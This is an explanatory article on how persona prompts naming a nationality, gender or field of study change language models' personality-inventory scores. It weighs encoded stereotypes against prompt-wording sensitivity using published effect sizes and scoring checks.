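# Persona prompts and language model personality scores: stereotype or prompt sensitivity

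## Personality inventories, persona prompts and the two explanations

A persona prompt instructs a language model to answer as, or about, a particular kind of person, such as a woman or an adult from South Korea. Adding one before a personality questionnaire often changes the model's scores, and researchers disagree about why. The model may have learned social stereotypes from its training text and applied them when it read the word "woman". Or its answers may change whenever the prompt is edited, in which case adding "woman" has an effect because it is an edit, not because of a stereotype. The two explanations have very different consequences for anyone who audits models for bias or uses them in place of human survey respondents, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the questionnaires work.

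### The Big Five and its questionnaires

Most personality research describes people by five broad traits, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Self-Report Questionnaires to Measure Big Five Personality Traits in Children and Adolescents* (Vicentini, Raccanello and Burro, 2025) traces them to two lines of research. In one, researchers searched the vocabularies of many languages for words about character. In the other, they ran factor analyses on existing questionnaires to find groups of answers that rise and fall together. The traits are called "big" because each covers several narrower ones. Extraversion includes sociability and assertiveness, and neuroticism includes anxiety, irritability and depression. Some questionnaires reverse neuroticism and report it as emotional stability. On a five-point scale, emotional stability is 6 minus neuroticism,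 the conversion that *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) uses. Reversing the trait flips the sign of every result for it, so it helps to check which version a study reports.

A personality inventory is a fixed list of statements, called items, with a scoring key. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain collection of such items. Its 50-item questionnaire has ten items for each of five traits, and respondents rate how accurately each item describes them, from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate"). Agreement indicates more of the trait if the item is forward-keyed and less if it is reverse-keyed. The scorer therefore flips each reverse-keyed answer by subtracting it from the sum of the scale's minimum and maximum, which is 6 here, so a 5 becomes a 1.

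Four of the extraversion items are enough to show the method. Respondent A is outgoing and reads the items, while Respondent B answers 4 to every one.

| Item | Key | A answers | A scores | B answers | B scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | forward | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Start conversations | forward | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Don't talk a lot | reverse | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Keep in the background | reverse | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
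| Average | | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The IPIP rule is to sum the scored values (18 for A, 12 for B), but many studies of language models average them instead. B contradicted itself by agreeing both that it is the life of the party and that it keeps in the background, and the reverse-keyed items bring its score back to the middle of the scale. On the two forward-keyed items alone, B would have averaged 4.0 and appeared extraverted.

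Forgetting the reversal causes the opposite error, since A then scores a neutral 3.0. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents, corrects a mistake of this kind in an earlier analysis. The answers to 13 reverse-keyed items were already reversed in the human data file but still raw in the model file. This mismatch roughly doubled the apparent distance between models and people on those items.

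### Putting the questions to a model

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, sent their models one item per prompt. Each prompt opened with an instruction to match a short biography (one included the line "My favorite food is mushroom ravioli"), then gave the item and the answer scale. The researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to each option as the next piece of text and took the most likely option as its answer, without having the model generate any text. Sending items singly keeps the content of one item from influencing the answer to another, which can happen when the whole questionnaire goes into a single prompt.

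Other teams let the model write freely and then match its text to an option. The main problem with this method is stray text. Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) tried it in *R.U.Psycho?* on open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr families. With a plainly worded prompt, their matching rule could not assign 1.99% of replies to any option. Asking for a structured data format reduced that to 1.17%. Whichever method produces the number, it is then scored the same way as a person's answer.

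### What goes into a persona prompt

There are two types of persona prompts, and treating them alike causes much confusion. Some contain an identity descriptor, a word or phrase that names a social group. In *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak (2023) told GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 only "You are playing the role of an adult from South Korea", or from the United States. Others contain a trait descriptor, which states the personality directly. Serapio-García and colleagues combined 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to request any Big Five trait at nine levels.

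Trait descriptors work well. In eleven of the twelve models that Serapio-García and colleagues tested this way, the scores followed the requested level, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying AI Psychology*, moved the neuroticism score of Mixtral 8x7B from 2 to 5 with a role-play prompt describing the trait. But asking a model to play an extremely talkative person and then measuring its extraversion mostly tests whether it follows instructions, and has no bearing on stereotypes. The dispute is about prompts such as "An adult from South Korea", which mention no trait. If such a prompt produces a particular level of extraversion, that level came from something the model learned or from the way it reacts to prompts.

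In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the prompts of 47 papers and found two recurring choices in how they introduce an identity. The first is how to assign the role, which can be done directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman") or through an interview transcript that the model continues. The second is how to indicate the group, which can be done with a plain label, a category and value ("a person of gender 'female'") or only a name such as "Ms. Hernandez". The team suspected that plain labels would trigger stereotypes more readily than names, because training text may tie group terms more directly to group characteristics. In tests on five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families, names and the interview format did produce less stereotyped self-descriptions. However, these were free-text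 descriptions, and inventory scores may not behave the same way.

Studies also differ in whether the model answers as a person or rates one. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), the model acts out a persona and rates how well statements beginning "I see myself as someone who" describe it. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) rewrote 82 questionnaire items in the third person ("This person is the life of the party") and had 14 models rate 10,000 invented Indians. The second format is closer to how psychologists measure stereotypes, which is by asking people to rate others. In the first format, the way a model usually describes itself may affect how it answers in the role. Few studies use both formats, so it is safer not to assume that a result from one applies to the other.

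### Measuring the shift

The persona shift is the score with a persona prompt minus the score with a comparison prompt. The comparison prompt might be the questionnaire alone, the same persona prompt naming a different group, or a control persona that changes the prompt just as much but should be unrelated to the trait. These comparisons give different shifts, so readers can't interpret a shift unless they know which one was used.

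To put shifts from different scales on one footing, researchers use Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

where M₁ and M₂ are the averages and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations of two groups of equal size. Niszczota and colleagues used the Ten-Item Personality Inventory, which has two items per trait, and ran each condition 1,000 times in August 2023. GPT-4 as an American averaged 10.04 on extraversion (standard deviation 0.99), and as a South Korean 9.60 (1.55). The gap is 0.44, the pooled standard deviation 1.30, and d is 0.34. The human samples they compared it with had averages of 8.88 (2.90) and 8.47 (2.67), a gap of 0.41 and a d of 0.15. So the raw gaps nearly match, and the model's d is more than twice the human one only because its answers vary much less from run to run than people vary from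 one another. Even that variation depends on a setting, since the team had turned the randomness of the output up to its maximum.

The result here also depends on the comparison prompt. In those runs, the American persona answered in English and the South Korean persona in Korean. When both answered the English questionnaire, the South Korean average fell to 8.90 and d rose to 1.10.

### The two explanations, and a third source

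The first explanation is that the model has encoded a stereotype. It has learned to associate a social group with a trait, and it applies that association to anyone given the group's label. If this is why the scores shift, the direction should depend on which group the prompt names, and should stay the same when the prompt is reworded but names the same group.

The second explanation is prompt sensitivity, which strictly means that answers change when the wording, order or format changes but the meaning does not. People show little of it. According to the IPIP site, the order of items and the number of answer options hardly matter. Models show more, and *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which equivalent prompts and reordered options produced significantly different trait scores. A persona prompt does change the meaning, but on this explanation the meaning contributes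 little to the change in scores, and a shift after "an adult from South Korea" is the same kind of shift as one after a paraphrase. If so, an irrelevant sentence of similar length should move the scores about as far, and rewording the persona could well reverse the direction.

Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, described the second explanation as a placebo effect. They put cues with and without cultural content in front of questions on etiquette, general knowledge and ethics. The answers of Llama 3, Mistral v0.2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo varied significantly with both kinds of cue; GPT-4 was the exception. The study did not test personality, but the variation in the other three models is what one would expect if a cue can change answers whatever its content.

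A statistically significant persona shift does not show which explanation is right. The test checks whether two averages differ by more than chance variation between runs would produce, and both explanations predict that they do. GPT-4 might score lower on extraversion because it associates Koreans with reserve, or because replacing "the United States" with "South Korea" changes the output for reasons unrelated to Koreans. Significance is also easy to reach when the respondent is a program, because researchers can detect smaller differences by adding runs. With 1,000 runs per condition, Niszczota and colleagues had a 95% chance of detecting a d as small as 0.19, on what they call the charitable assumption that the runs are independent. Pandey, Saha and Choudhury, in *To Generate or Discriminate?*, raise the same problem with identity prompts in cultural research, where prompt sensitivity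 makes it hard to tell a biased model from a badly designed task. Separating the explanations takes experiments with control personas and reworded templates.

Stereotyping and prompt sensitivity can both contribute to the same shift in scores. Suppose a model averages 3.4 on agreeableness with no persona, 3.7 as "a person", 3.8 as "a man" and 3.9 as "a woman". The score for "a woman" is 0.5 above the score with no persona, but 0.3 of that appears with a persona that names no group, and the woman scores only 0.1 higher than the man. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) found something like this mixture in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 for medical, salary and legal advice, and recorded how far each cue moved the answer to each question. With the same type of cue, the pattern of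 movement for Black users correlated at about 0.98 with the pattern for white users. For the same group under different types of cue, such as a name and a dialect, the correlation was only 0.66. How the prompt signalled identity therefore mattered more than which identity it signalled. However, a correlation ignores any constant gap, so the groups could still differ by a steady amount even at 0.98, and explicit labels did separate them somewhat more (0.89). *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) similarly reports that average answers agree well across cues, but the gaps between groups depend on the cue.

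Response bias is a third source and belongs to neither explanation. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) defines it as a tendency to respond toward one end of the scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the item's content. Respondent B in the table is an extreme case, but such cases occur. Five of the 56 models in the study gave the same number to every item of a 300-item inventory.

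A persona could change only how readily a model agrees. Suppose it adds one point to every raw answer on the 50-item IPIP questionnaire. Extraversion has five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed items, so its average does not change. Openness (which IPIP labels intellect or imagination) has seven forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed items, so its average rises by 0.4. Emotional stability has two and eight, so its average falls by 0.6. An unwary reader would wrongly conclude that the model's answers reflect a stereotype of the group as imaginative and anxious.

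### Beliefs, averages and attributions

Arguments about persona shifts often fail to distinguish what people believe about a group, how its members score on average, and what a model attributes to someone with the group's label. Researchers can measure beliefs by asking people to describe a typical South Korean, and average scores by giving South Koreans the inventory. Prompting a model measures only the model's attributions. Rahul and colleagues present their scores as a record of how models treat combinations of labels, and make no claim about how bias affects India's population.

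In the human samples that Niszczota and colleagues used, Americans scored higher than South Koreans on all five traits (counting emotional stability rather than neuroticism). GPT-4 reproduced all five directions when each persona answered in its own language, but its effect sizes differed from the human ones (d = 0.88 against 0.48 for agreeableness, and 0.59 against 0.99 for openness). The researchers favor the explanation that the model had picked up real tendencies from its training text. They doubt that it was imitating stereotypes, because research finds that national stereotypes are often inaccurate, and inaccurate stereotypes would not have helped it match the human data. They call this discussion largely speculative.

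That argument concerns where the association came from. A model can learn a group difference from accurate data and still apply it to every individual with that label. "Encoded stereotype", as defined here, includes both this case and cases where the belief is false.

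## How far identity descriptors move the scores

Identity descriptors move personality scores, though usually by much less than trait descriptors do. Measuring the difference takes some care because studies use questionnaires with different scales, and Cohen's d can mislead when the respondent is a program. A simple way to compare gaps across scales is to express each as a share of its scale's range. For example, a gap of 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5 and a gap of 1.2 points on a scale from 2 to 14 both cover 10% of the range.

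### Trait descriptors as a yardstick

Serapio-García and colleagues combined their nine levels of each Big Five trait with 50 short biographies and ran a 300-item inventory on each of the 2,250 combinations. They then calculated the rank correlation between the requested level and the score. A correlation of 1 would mean that a higher requested level always produced a higher score.

| Model | Correlation (weakest to strongest trait) | Average change from lowest to highest level (maximum 4) |
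|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.96 to 0.98 | 3.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.95 to 0.98 | 2.95 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.81 to 0.91 | 2.46 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.94 to 0.97 | 3.67 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.93 to 0.96 | 3.14 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.56 to 0.85 | 1.55 |

Of the twelve models, only Llama 2-Chat 7B had an average correlation below 0.80. However, the correlation doesn't measure the size of the change. Mistral 7B Instruct passed 0.80 because its scores roughly followed the order of the levels, but they moved by only 0.78 points on average between the lowest and highest levels.

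When prompts set one trait at a time, trait descriptors moved scores by 89% of the available range in GPT-4o and 62% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. When prompts set all five traits at once, each to an extreme, the average change fell to 2.52 points in GPT-4o (63% of the range) and 0.98 in GPT-3.5 Turbo (25%). The five-trait figures are arguably the fairer comparison for identity descriptors, since a nationality or a gender may carry associations with several traits together.

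### Americans and South Koreans in GPT-4

The most informative study of identity descriptors is still the one by Niszczota and colleagues. They tested every combination of persona nationality, questionnaire language and model, with eight conditions and 8,000 simulated respondents in total. The human figures came from the studies that introduced the English and Korean versions of the questionnaire, which scores each trait from 2 to 14.

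The table compares Americans answering in English with South Koreans answering in Korean. The gap is the American average minus the South Korean average, and the spread is the pooled standard deviation, both calculated from the published figures. The d values are as published, so they can differ by a few hundredths from the gap divided by the spread.

| Trait | Human gap | Human spread | Human d | GPT-4 gap | GPT-4 spread | GPT-4 d |
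|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.41 | 2.79 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 1.30 | 0.34 |
| Agreeableness | 0.96 | 2.15 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.38 | 2.48 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Emotional stability | 1.30 | 2.64 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 1.02 | 0.52 |
| Openness | 2.30 | 2.33 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 1.21 | 0.59 |

GPT-4 exaggerated the national difference on four of the five traits when the difference is measured by d, but understated it on four of the five when it is measured in points. The measures disagree because d divides the gap by the spread of scores, and the human spread is roughly two to three times the model's. Dividing GPT-4's gaps by the human spread instead gives d values of 0.16, 0.34, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.31. The value for extraversion is about equal to the human one, and the other four are well below their human counterparts.

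The published d is the right number for judging whether GPT-4 separates the two nationalities reliably from run to run, but it is a poor guide to whether the model exaggerates a difference between people. Readers should look for the standard deviations when a headline says that a model's stereotypes are "twice as large as reality".

The gaps shrank because GPT-4 gave both sets of personas flattering scores, especially the South Korean ones. Its averages exceeded the human averages by 1.11 points for Americans and 1.70 for South Koreans. Niszczota and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on human feedback raised both sets of scores.

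GPT-4's match with the direction of the human differences on all five traits is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Americans scored higher on every trait. A model that tended to describe Americans a little more favorably would also have matched all five. A country pair whose differences went in both directions would have been a harder test. GPT-3.5 did not reproduce the full pattern even on this easier test, and its answers to the two items for each trait were extremely inconsistent with each other.

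GPT-4 also had some trouble of this kind. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistent the answers to a scale's items are with each other, and 0.70 is a common minimum. Emotional stability had an alpha of 0.73 in the original human study, but only 0.19 (English) and 0.16 (Korean) in the simulated answers. Two-item scales tend to have low alphas, but at these values it isn't clear that the two answers reflect one trait.

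### How much of the gap comes from the nationality label

The comparison above changes both the persona's nationality and the questionnaire's language, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the identity descriptor. The other conditions allow comparisons in which only one of the two changes. In this table, the nationality gap is American minus South Korean, and the language gap is English minus Korean.

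| Trait | Nationality gap, English questionnaire | Nationality gap, Korean questionnaire | Language gap, American persona | Language gap, South Korean persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 1.14 | 1.06 | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Agreeableness | 0.29 | −0.12 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Emotional stability | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Openness | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

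The first and last columns add up to the GPT-4 gap in the earlier table. Conscientiousness had the largest d in that table, 1.10. Switching the questionnaire from English to Korean accounts for 0.86 of its 1.00-point gap, and the words "South Korea" account for the other 0.14. The questionnaire's language also accounts for most of the gap in agreeableness and emotional stability. For extraversion, the nationality label lowered the South Korean score by more than a point, but the Korean questionnaire raised it by 0.70, which hid most of the label's effect.

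The label has a clear effect on extraversion (d = 1.10 in English and 0.72 in Korean), a moderate one on openness (0.46 and 0.36), and little on the other traits. The direction of its effect on agreeableness depends on the language. With the English questionnaire, the label moved scores by an average of 3.6% of the scale, and extraversion scores by 9.5%. These shifts are small compared with the 63% that trait descriptors produced in GPT-4o with all five traits set at once, even allowing for the difference between the two models.

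The traits that differ most between the two countries are not reliably the ones that differ most between GPT-4's personas. The correlation between GPT-4's five d values and the five human ones is about +0.27 when each persona answers in its own language, −0.50 when both answer in English and −0.30 when both answer in Korean. The negative values arise because the human difference is largest in openness and smallest in extraversion, while the nationality label affected extraversion most.

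With only five traits, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the 95% interval around +0.27 runs from roughly −0.80 to +0.93. Leaving out extraversion changes the sign of all three correlations, to −0.36, +0.65 and +0.75. The data support the claim that GPT-4 tends to score Americans higher, as the human samples do, but they are too limited to show whether it gets the relative sizes of the differences right.

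### Gender and field of study in GPT-4o

Ferreira, Amidei and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, tested more detailed personas on a different questionnaire, the abbreviated Eysenck. Its 24 yes-or-no items form four scales, each scored from 0 to 6: extraversion, neuroticism, psychoticism (roughly, impulsiveness and trouble following rules) and a "lie" scale that measures the wish to make a good impression. The team generated 826 simulated students, 655 of them women, to match the ages and genders of a real sample of Spanish university students. GPT-4o wrote a description of each simulated student and then answered the questionnaire as that student in six languages.

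In the real sample, women scored 0.58 points higher than men on neuroticism. The simulated women also scored higher than the simulated men in every language, by 0.58 (Turkish) to 1.19 points (Slovak). These gaps are 10% to 20% of the scale, or a d of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the real students. Neither the real nor the simulated students showed a significant gender difference in extraversion.

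The simulated and real results match less closely on the other two scales. Real men and women differed on the lie scale, but simulated ones did not in any language. On psychoticism, simulated men scored significantly higher than simulated women only in Spanish, by 0.35 points. Real men also scored higher, but the published table appears to swap the women's mean and standard deviation. The listed mean of 1.25 cannot be combined with the men's 1.88 to give the overall average of 1.71. If the women's mean is instead 1.67, the figure printed as the standard deviation, the averages are consistent and the real gap is about 0.21.

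The low variation that inflated d in GPT-4 is absent here. The simulated students varied more than the real ones on extraversion, with standard deviations between 2.55 and 2.85 against 1.83. The results differ because Niszczota and colleagues reran one short prompt, while Ferreira and colleagues used 826 different descriptions. The alphas for extraversion ranged from 0.94 to 0.98, so a simulated student tended to answer all six items as a thorough extravert or a thorough introvert, more consistently than real people do.

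Field of study had a far larger effect than gender. In English, art and design students averaged 5.83 out of 6 on neuroticism and 0.47 on extraversion, while business students averaged 1.35 and 4.88. Across the six languages, the gap in neuroticism between the highest and lowest fields ranged from 3.24 to 4.48 points, or 54% to 75% of the scale. Comparing only the highest and lowest of five fields exaggerates the contrast with gender somewhat, but not enough to explain it.

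These effects are about as large as those of trait descriptors, and trait descriptors within the personas may partly explain them. The researchers supplied only age and gender, and GPT-4o chose the field of study and wrote the rest of the description. If it tended to write art students as sensitive loners, the later score reflects that text as much as the words "art and design". The model would still have associated the field with those traits, but it would have done so when writing the description, and the questionnaire would only be measuring the result. The same problem applies to gender, since GPT-4o may have given men and women different fields and hobbies. A prompt containing only "a student of fine arts" would be a cleaner test.

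Ferreira and colleagues also ran GPT-4o without any persona, 100 times in each language. Compared with these runs, the student personas lowered extraversion in all six languages, by 0.36 to 1.49 points. In Spanish it fell from 3.60 to 2.21, further from the average of 4.56 among the real students the model was meant to imitate. The male and female personas differed by at most 0.33 points on this trait, so most of the shift was common to both genders.

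The no-persona score is an unreliable baseline, though. In Spanish, GPT-4o averaged 0.26 on extraversion at a temperature of 0, the setting with the least randomness. Raising the temperature to 0.5 brought the average to 3.41, a change of more than half the scale.

### Demographic profiles of real people

*Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours* (Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow, 2024) tested personas with more demographic detail than a nationality or gender alone. The tests ran in January 2024 on the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The study drew 1,000 people at random from a large British personality survey and gave each a matching persona that stated age, sex, ethnic background, education, occupation, income, relationship status and other details. It compared these with 150 generic personas, each made of four or five random sentences about a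 person's life. Every persona answered the 44-item Big Five Inventory and eight related tests.

Answers were more coherent with the generic personas than with the demographic ones. GPT-4 reached an alpha of at least 0.70 on all 13 scales with the generic personas, but on only four with the demographic personas. GPT-3.5 reached that level on three scales with the demographic personas. Answers with the demographic personas were also mostly desirable (agreeable, conscientious, extraverted, open and calm) and clustered at 2 and 4 on the five-point scale.

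Alpha can be low here even if the model did not answer at random, because alpha depends on differences between respondents. If 1,000 demographic profiles all produce much the same pleasant person, the items share little variance, and alpha drops even though each answer is sensible. Random sentences about a person's habits are more informative about character than age and income are, as Petrov and colleagues point out, so they can make the personas differ more. On this reading, the low alphas are another sign that demographic descriptors have weak effects on scores.

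Each demographic persona matched a real person, so the team could also compare the models' trait scores with that person's own. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4 was off by 0.62 points on average and GPT-3.5 by 0.63. GPT-4 had a dozen facts about each person, but it probably did no better than guessing the population average for everyone. If scores follow a bell curve, that guess is off by about 0.8 standard deviations on average. Standard deviations on this inventory are commonly between 0.6 and 0.8, which makes the error roughly 0.5 to 0.65 points.

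Demographics predict personality only weakly in people, so no one could do very well at this task. The models' errors were unrelated to any demographic variable, but they were larger for people who were less agreeable, less conscientious, more introverted, more neurotic or less open. The models would produce this pattern if they gave nearly everyone the same desirable profile, whether or not it fit.

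### Newer models

All of this evidence comes from GPT models released in 2023 and 2024, which newer systems have overtaken. The closest recent equivalent is a study of gender by Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*. In January 2026 they told six models to act as a hiring manager who had just decided to hire "Candidate A", and to rate the candidate on the HEXACO-100, a 100-item inventory of six traits. Only the candidate's sex changed. They ran each combination of model, language and sex 400 times.

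The clearest results are for emotionality, a trait that covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality, and so overlaps with neuroticism. The table gives d for women minus men. The human figures come from self-ratings.

| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human self-ratings | 0.98 (US) | 0.41 (South Korea) | 0.47 (Japan) | 0.65 (Hong Kong) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
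| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The effect clearly persists in some newer models. In Claude Opus 4.5, all 16 emotionality items moved in the same direction when the prompt was in Korean. More strikingly, the effect varies so much between models that no single number describes how far a gender label moves their scores. The word "female" had almost no effect in HyperCLOVA X and a very large one in Claude. Across 48 countries, the human d ranges from 0.41 to 1.19, and the models' range is about two and a half times as wide.

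The earlier warning about d applies here too, because these scores also come from rerunning the same few prompts. In Claude's Korean results, d was between 1.00 and 1.44 for each of the four components of emotionality, but 2.04 for the whole trait. Averaging more items cancels random variation between runs, so the denominator of d shrinks while the gap in points stays at the average of the components' gaps. Choi and colleagues describe Claude's effect as five times the South Korean baseline, which is correct for d but may be far off for points. They also compare a model's ratings of a stranger with people's ratings of themselves, and they state that the two do not measure the same thing.

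A match with the human value can also mislead. Syn-Pro, a model built for the Japanese market, came close to the Japanese figure on the overall trait (0.54 against 0.47) because it overstated the gender difference in sentimentality and understated it in fearfulness and anxiety.

Other work suggests that demographic details have limited weight when a prompt also states the persona's personality. In *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*, De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026) gave personas both demographic details and Big Five traits, and had them fill in mental health questionnaires. They then tried to predict the scores from different parts of the persona and from the model's written explanations. Demographic details alone explained no meaningful share of the variation in depression, anxiety or stress, whereas the stated level of neuroticism was among the strongest predictors of depression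 and anxiety. Income, however, was one of the main predictors of life satisfaction. The contrast between the two types of descriptor is the same here, although these outcomes aren't Big Five scores.

*Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) put personas of two genders and five continents through life events in 11 models and measured how far each event moved their Big Five scores. The typical movement hardly differed between the ten groups, with a median standard deviation of 0.044 points, though one model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, showed more than twice that. The study measured only change, so it would miss a constant gap between male and female personas.

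A small average effect can also hide large effects on particular questions. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, 31 questions from the World Values Survey, with and without a profile of up to eight demographic attributes. Answers to most questions barely changed, but answers to a few changed a lot. The survey covers attitudes, not personality, but a trait score is an average over items and could hide similar differences between them.

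There is direct evidence against applying the 2023 effect sizes to newer models, even with a correction. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They changed one persona attribute at a time, 57 in all, and recorded how far the model's preference between two answers moved. After training, the average effect was 0.76 to 4.96 times its earlier size, depending on the model. The change also differed between attributes. In OLMo-3, the first stage of training strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the effect of gender shrank in all three types of task. Knowing how training had changed the effects in one model barely improved predictions about another, so the size of a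 persona shift has to be measured again in each new model.

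## How far the scores move when only the wording changes

Changing an American persona to a South Korean one moved GPT-4's scores by about 3.5% of the scale on average. For comparison, edits that keep the prompt's meaning move scores by about 1% of the scale to more than 40%, depending mostly on which part of the prompt changes. These edits include rewording the instruction, the answer options or the items, reordering the items, translating the questionnaire, and introducing the persona differently.

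*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* lists human standard deviations of 0.66 to 0.90 points on the Big Five Inventory, which runs from 1 to 5. These percentages can therefore be compared with a human standard deviation of about a fifth of the scale. The same researchers ran the inventory 20 times per model with an unchanged prompt, and trait scores had standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.37 points in GPT-5 and 0.25 to 0.39 in GPT-4o. Changing the temperature or the amount of reasoning affected this spread but hardly moved the averages. In the tests by Ferreira and colleagues, however, temperature moved GPT-4o's Spanish extraversion score much further.

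### The instruction and the answer options

Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, took the prompts of three earlier studies and used them all on the same models, ChatGPT and the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each prompt presented the items of a 300-item IPIP inventory, with 60 items per trait. They differed as follows:

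- The lettered prompt asked how accurately a statement described the model, and offered options from "(A). Very Accurate" to "(E). Very Inaccurate".
- The numbered prompt asked how much a described person was like the model, from 1 ("Very much like me") to 5 ("Not like me at all"). It put the options before the statement.
- The bare-scale prompt listed no options. It asked for a number from 1 to 5, "with 1 being agree and 5 being disagree".

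The team set the temperature close to zero, so chance should have had little effect on the scores. ChatGPT scored 4.48 on openness with the lettered prompt, 3.32 with the numbered prompt and 2.57 with the bare scale. Researchers using only one of these prompts would have described it as very open, average or somewhat closed, depending on which they chose.

The team also reversed the order of the lettered and numbered options, and swapped the meaning of 1 and 5 on the bare scale. The table shows the average size of each change across the five traits, calculated from the published scores, with its share of the scale in brackets. The last column gives the number of significant differences among the 30 comparisons for each model.

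| Model | Switching from one prompt to another | Reversing the list of options | Swapping the meaning of 1 and 5 | Significant (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.15 (29%) | 0.38 (9%) | 0.95 (24%) | 29 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.83 (21%) | 0.29 (7%) | 0.51 (13%) | 19 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.18 (29%) | 0.55 (14%) | 1.20 (30%) | 26 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.73 (18%) | 0.42 (11%) | 1.72 (43%) | 24 |

For ChatGPT, switching prompts moved the average score by about one and a half human standard deviations. Its scores on the bare scale are almost mirror images, with openness at 2.57 in one direction and 3.60 in the other, and neuroticism at 2.52 and 3.55. ChatGPT would produce this pattern if it gave roughly the same digits, averaging around 3.5, regardless of which end of the scale meant "agree".

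However, these figures probably overstate how far the traits moved, because the published scores appear to leave the reverse-keyed items unreversed. When the lettered options ran backwards, Llama 2 13B averaged 4.0 on neuroticism with a standard deviation of 0, so all 60 items had a score of 4. The neuroticism scale contains statements about calm as well as anxiety, so with correct scoring the model would have had to agree with every anxious statement and disagree with every calm one. It more likely chose "Moderately Accurate" for every item. ChatGPT's neuroticism score of 4.27 with the lettered prompt is suspicious for the same reason, since GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 1.96 on the Big Five Inventory in the work on personality steering.

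If that reading is right, the table shows how much the prompt changes a model's level of agreement. Correct scoring would cancel part of that change. The finding that format changes the answers still holds, but the size of its effect on traits is less certain.

Gupta and colleagues recommend against using such tests to measure a model's personality at all. They argue that a question about oneself has no correct answer, so no one can show that one prompt is better than another. They also object to how Serapio-García and colleagues established reliability, which was to have one model take the test under many personas and treat the results as a population. They compare this to asking one person to take the test repeatedly while pretending to be different people.

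Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, separated the parts of the prompt more carefully and did reverse the reverse-keyed items. They gave a 120-item inventory to seven models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and three Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They wrote three versions of each part of the prompt and compared the scores for the same item. The table gives the average difference in points between two versions, with the range across models in brackets. The right-hand column shows the results when the model could see its earlier answers.

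| What changed | Each item alone | With earlier answers visible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | 0.07 (0 to 0.23) | 0.04 (0 to 0.17) |
| Wording of the items | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.84) | 0.36 (0.26 to 0.52) |
| Wording of the options | 0.58 (0.35 to 0.88) | 0.32 (0.14 to 0.51) |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.03) | 0.58 (0.17 to 0.97) |
| Order of the options | 0.83 (0.57 to 1.17) | 0.41 (0.18 to 0.68) |

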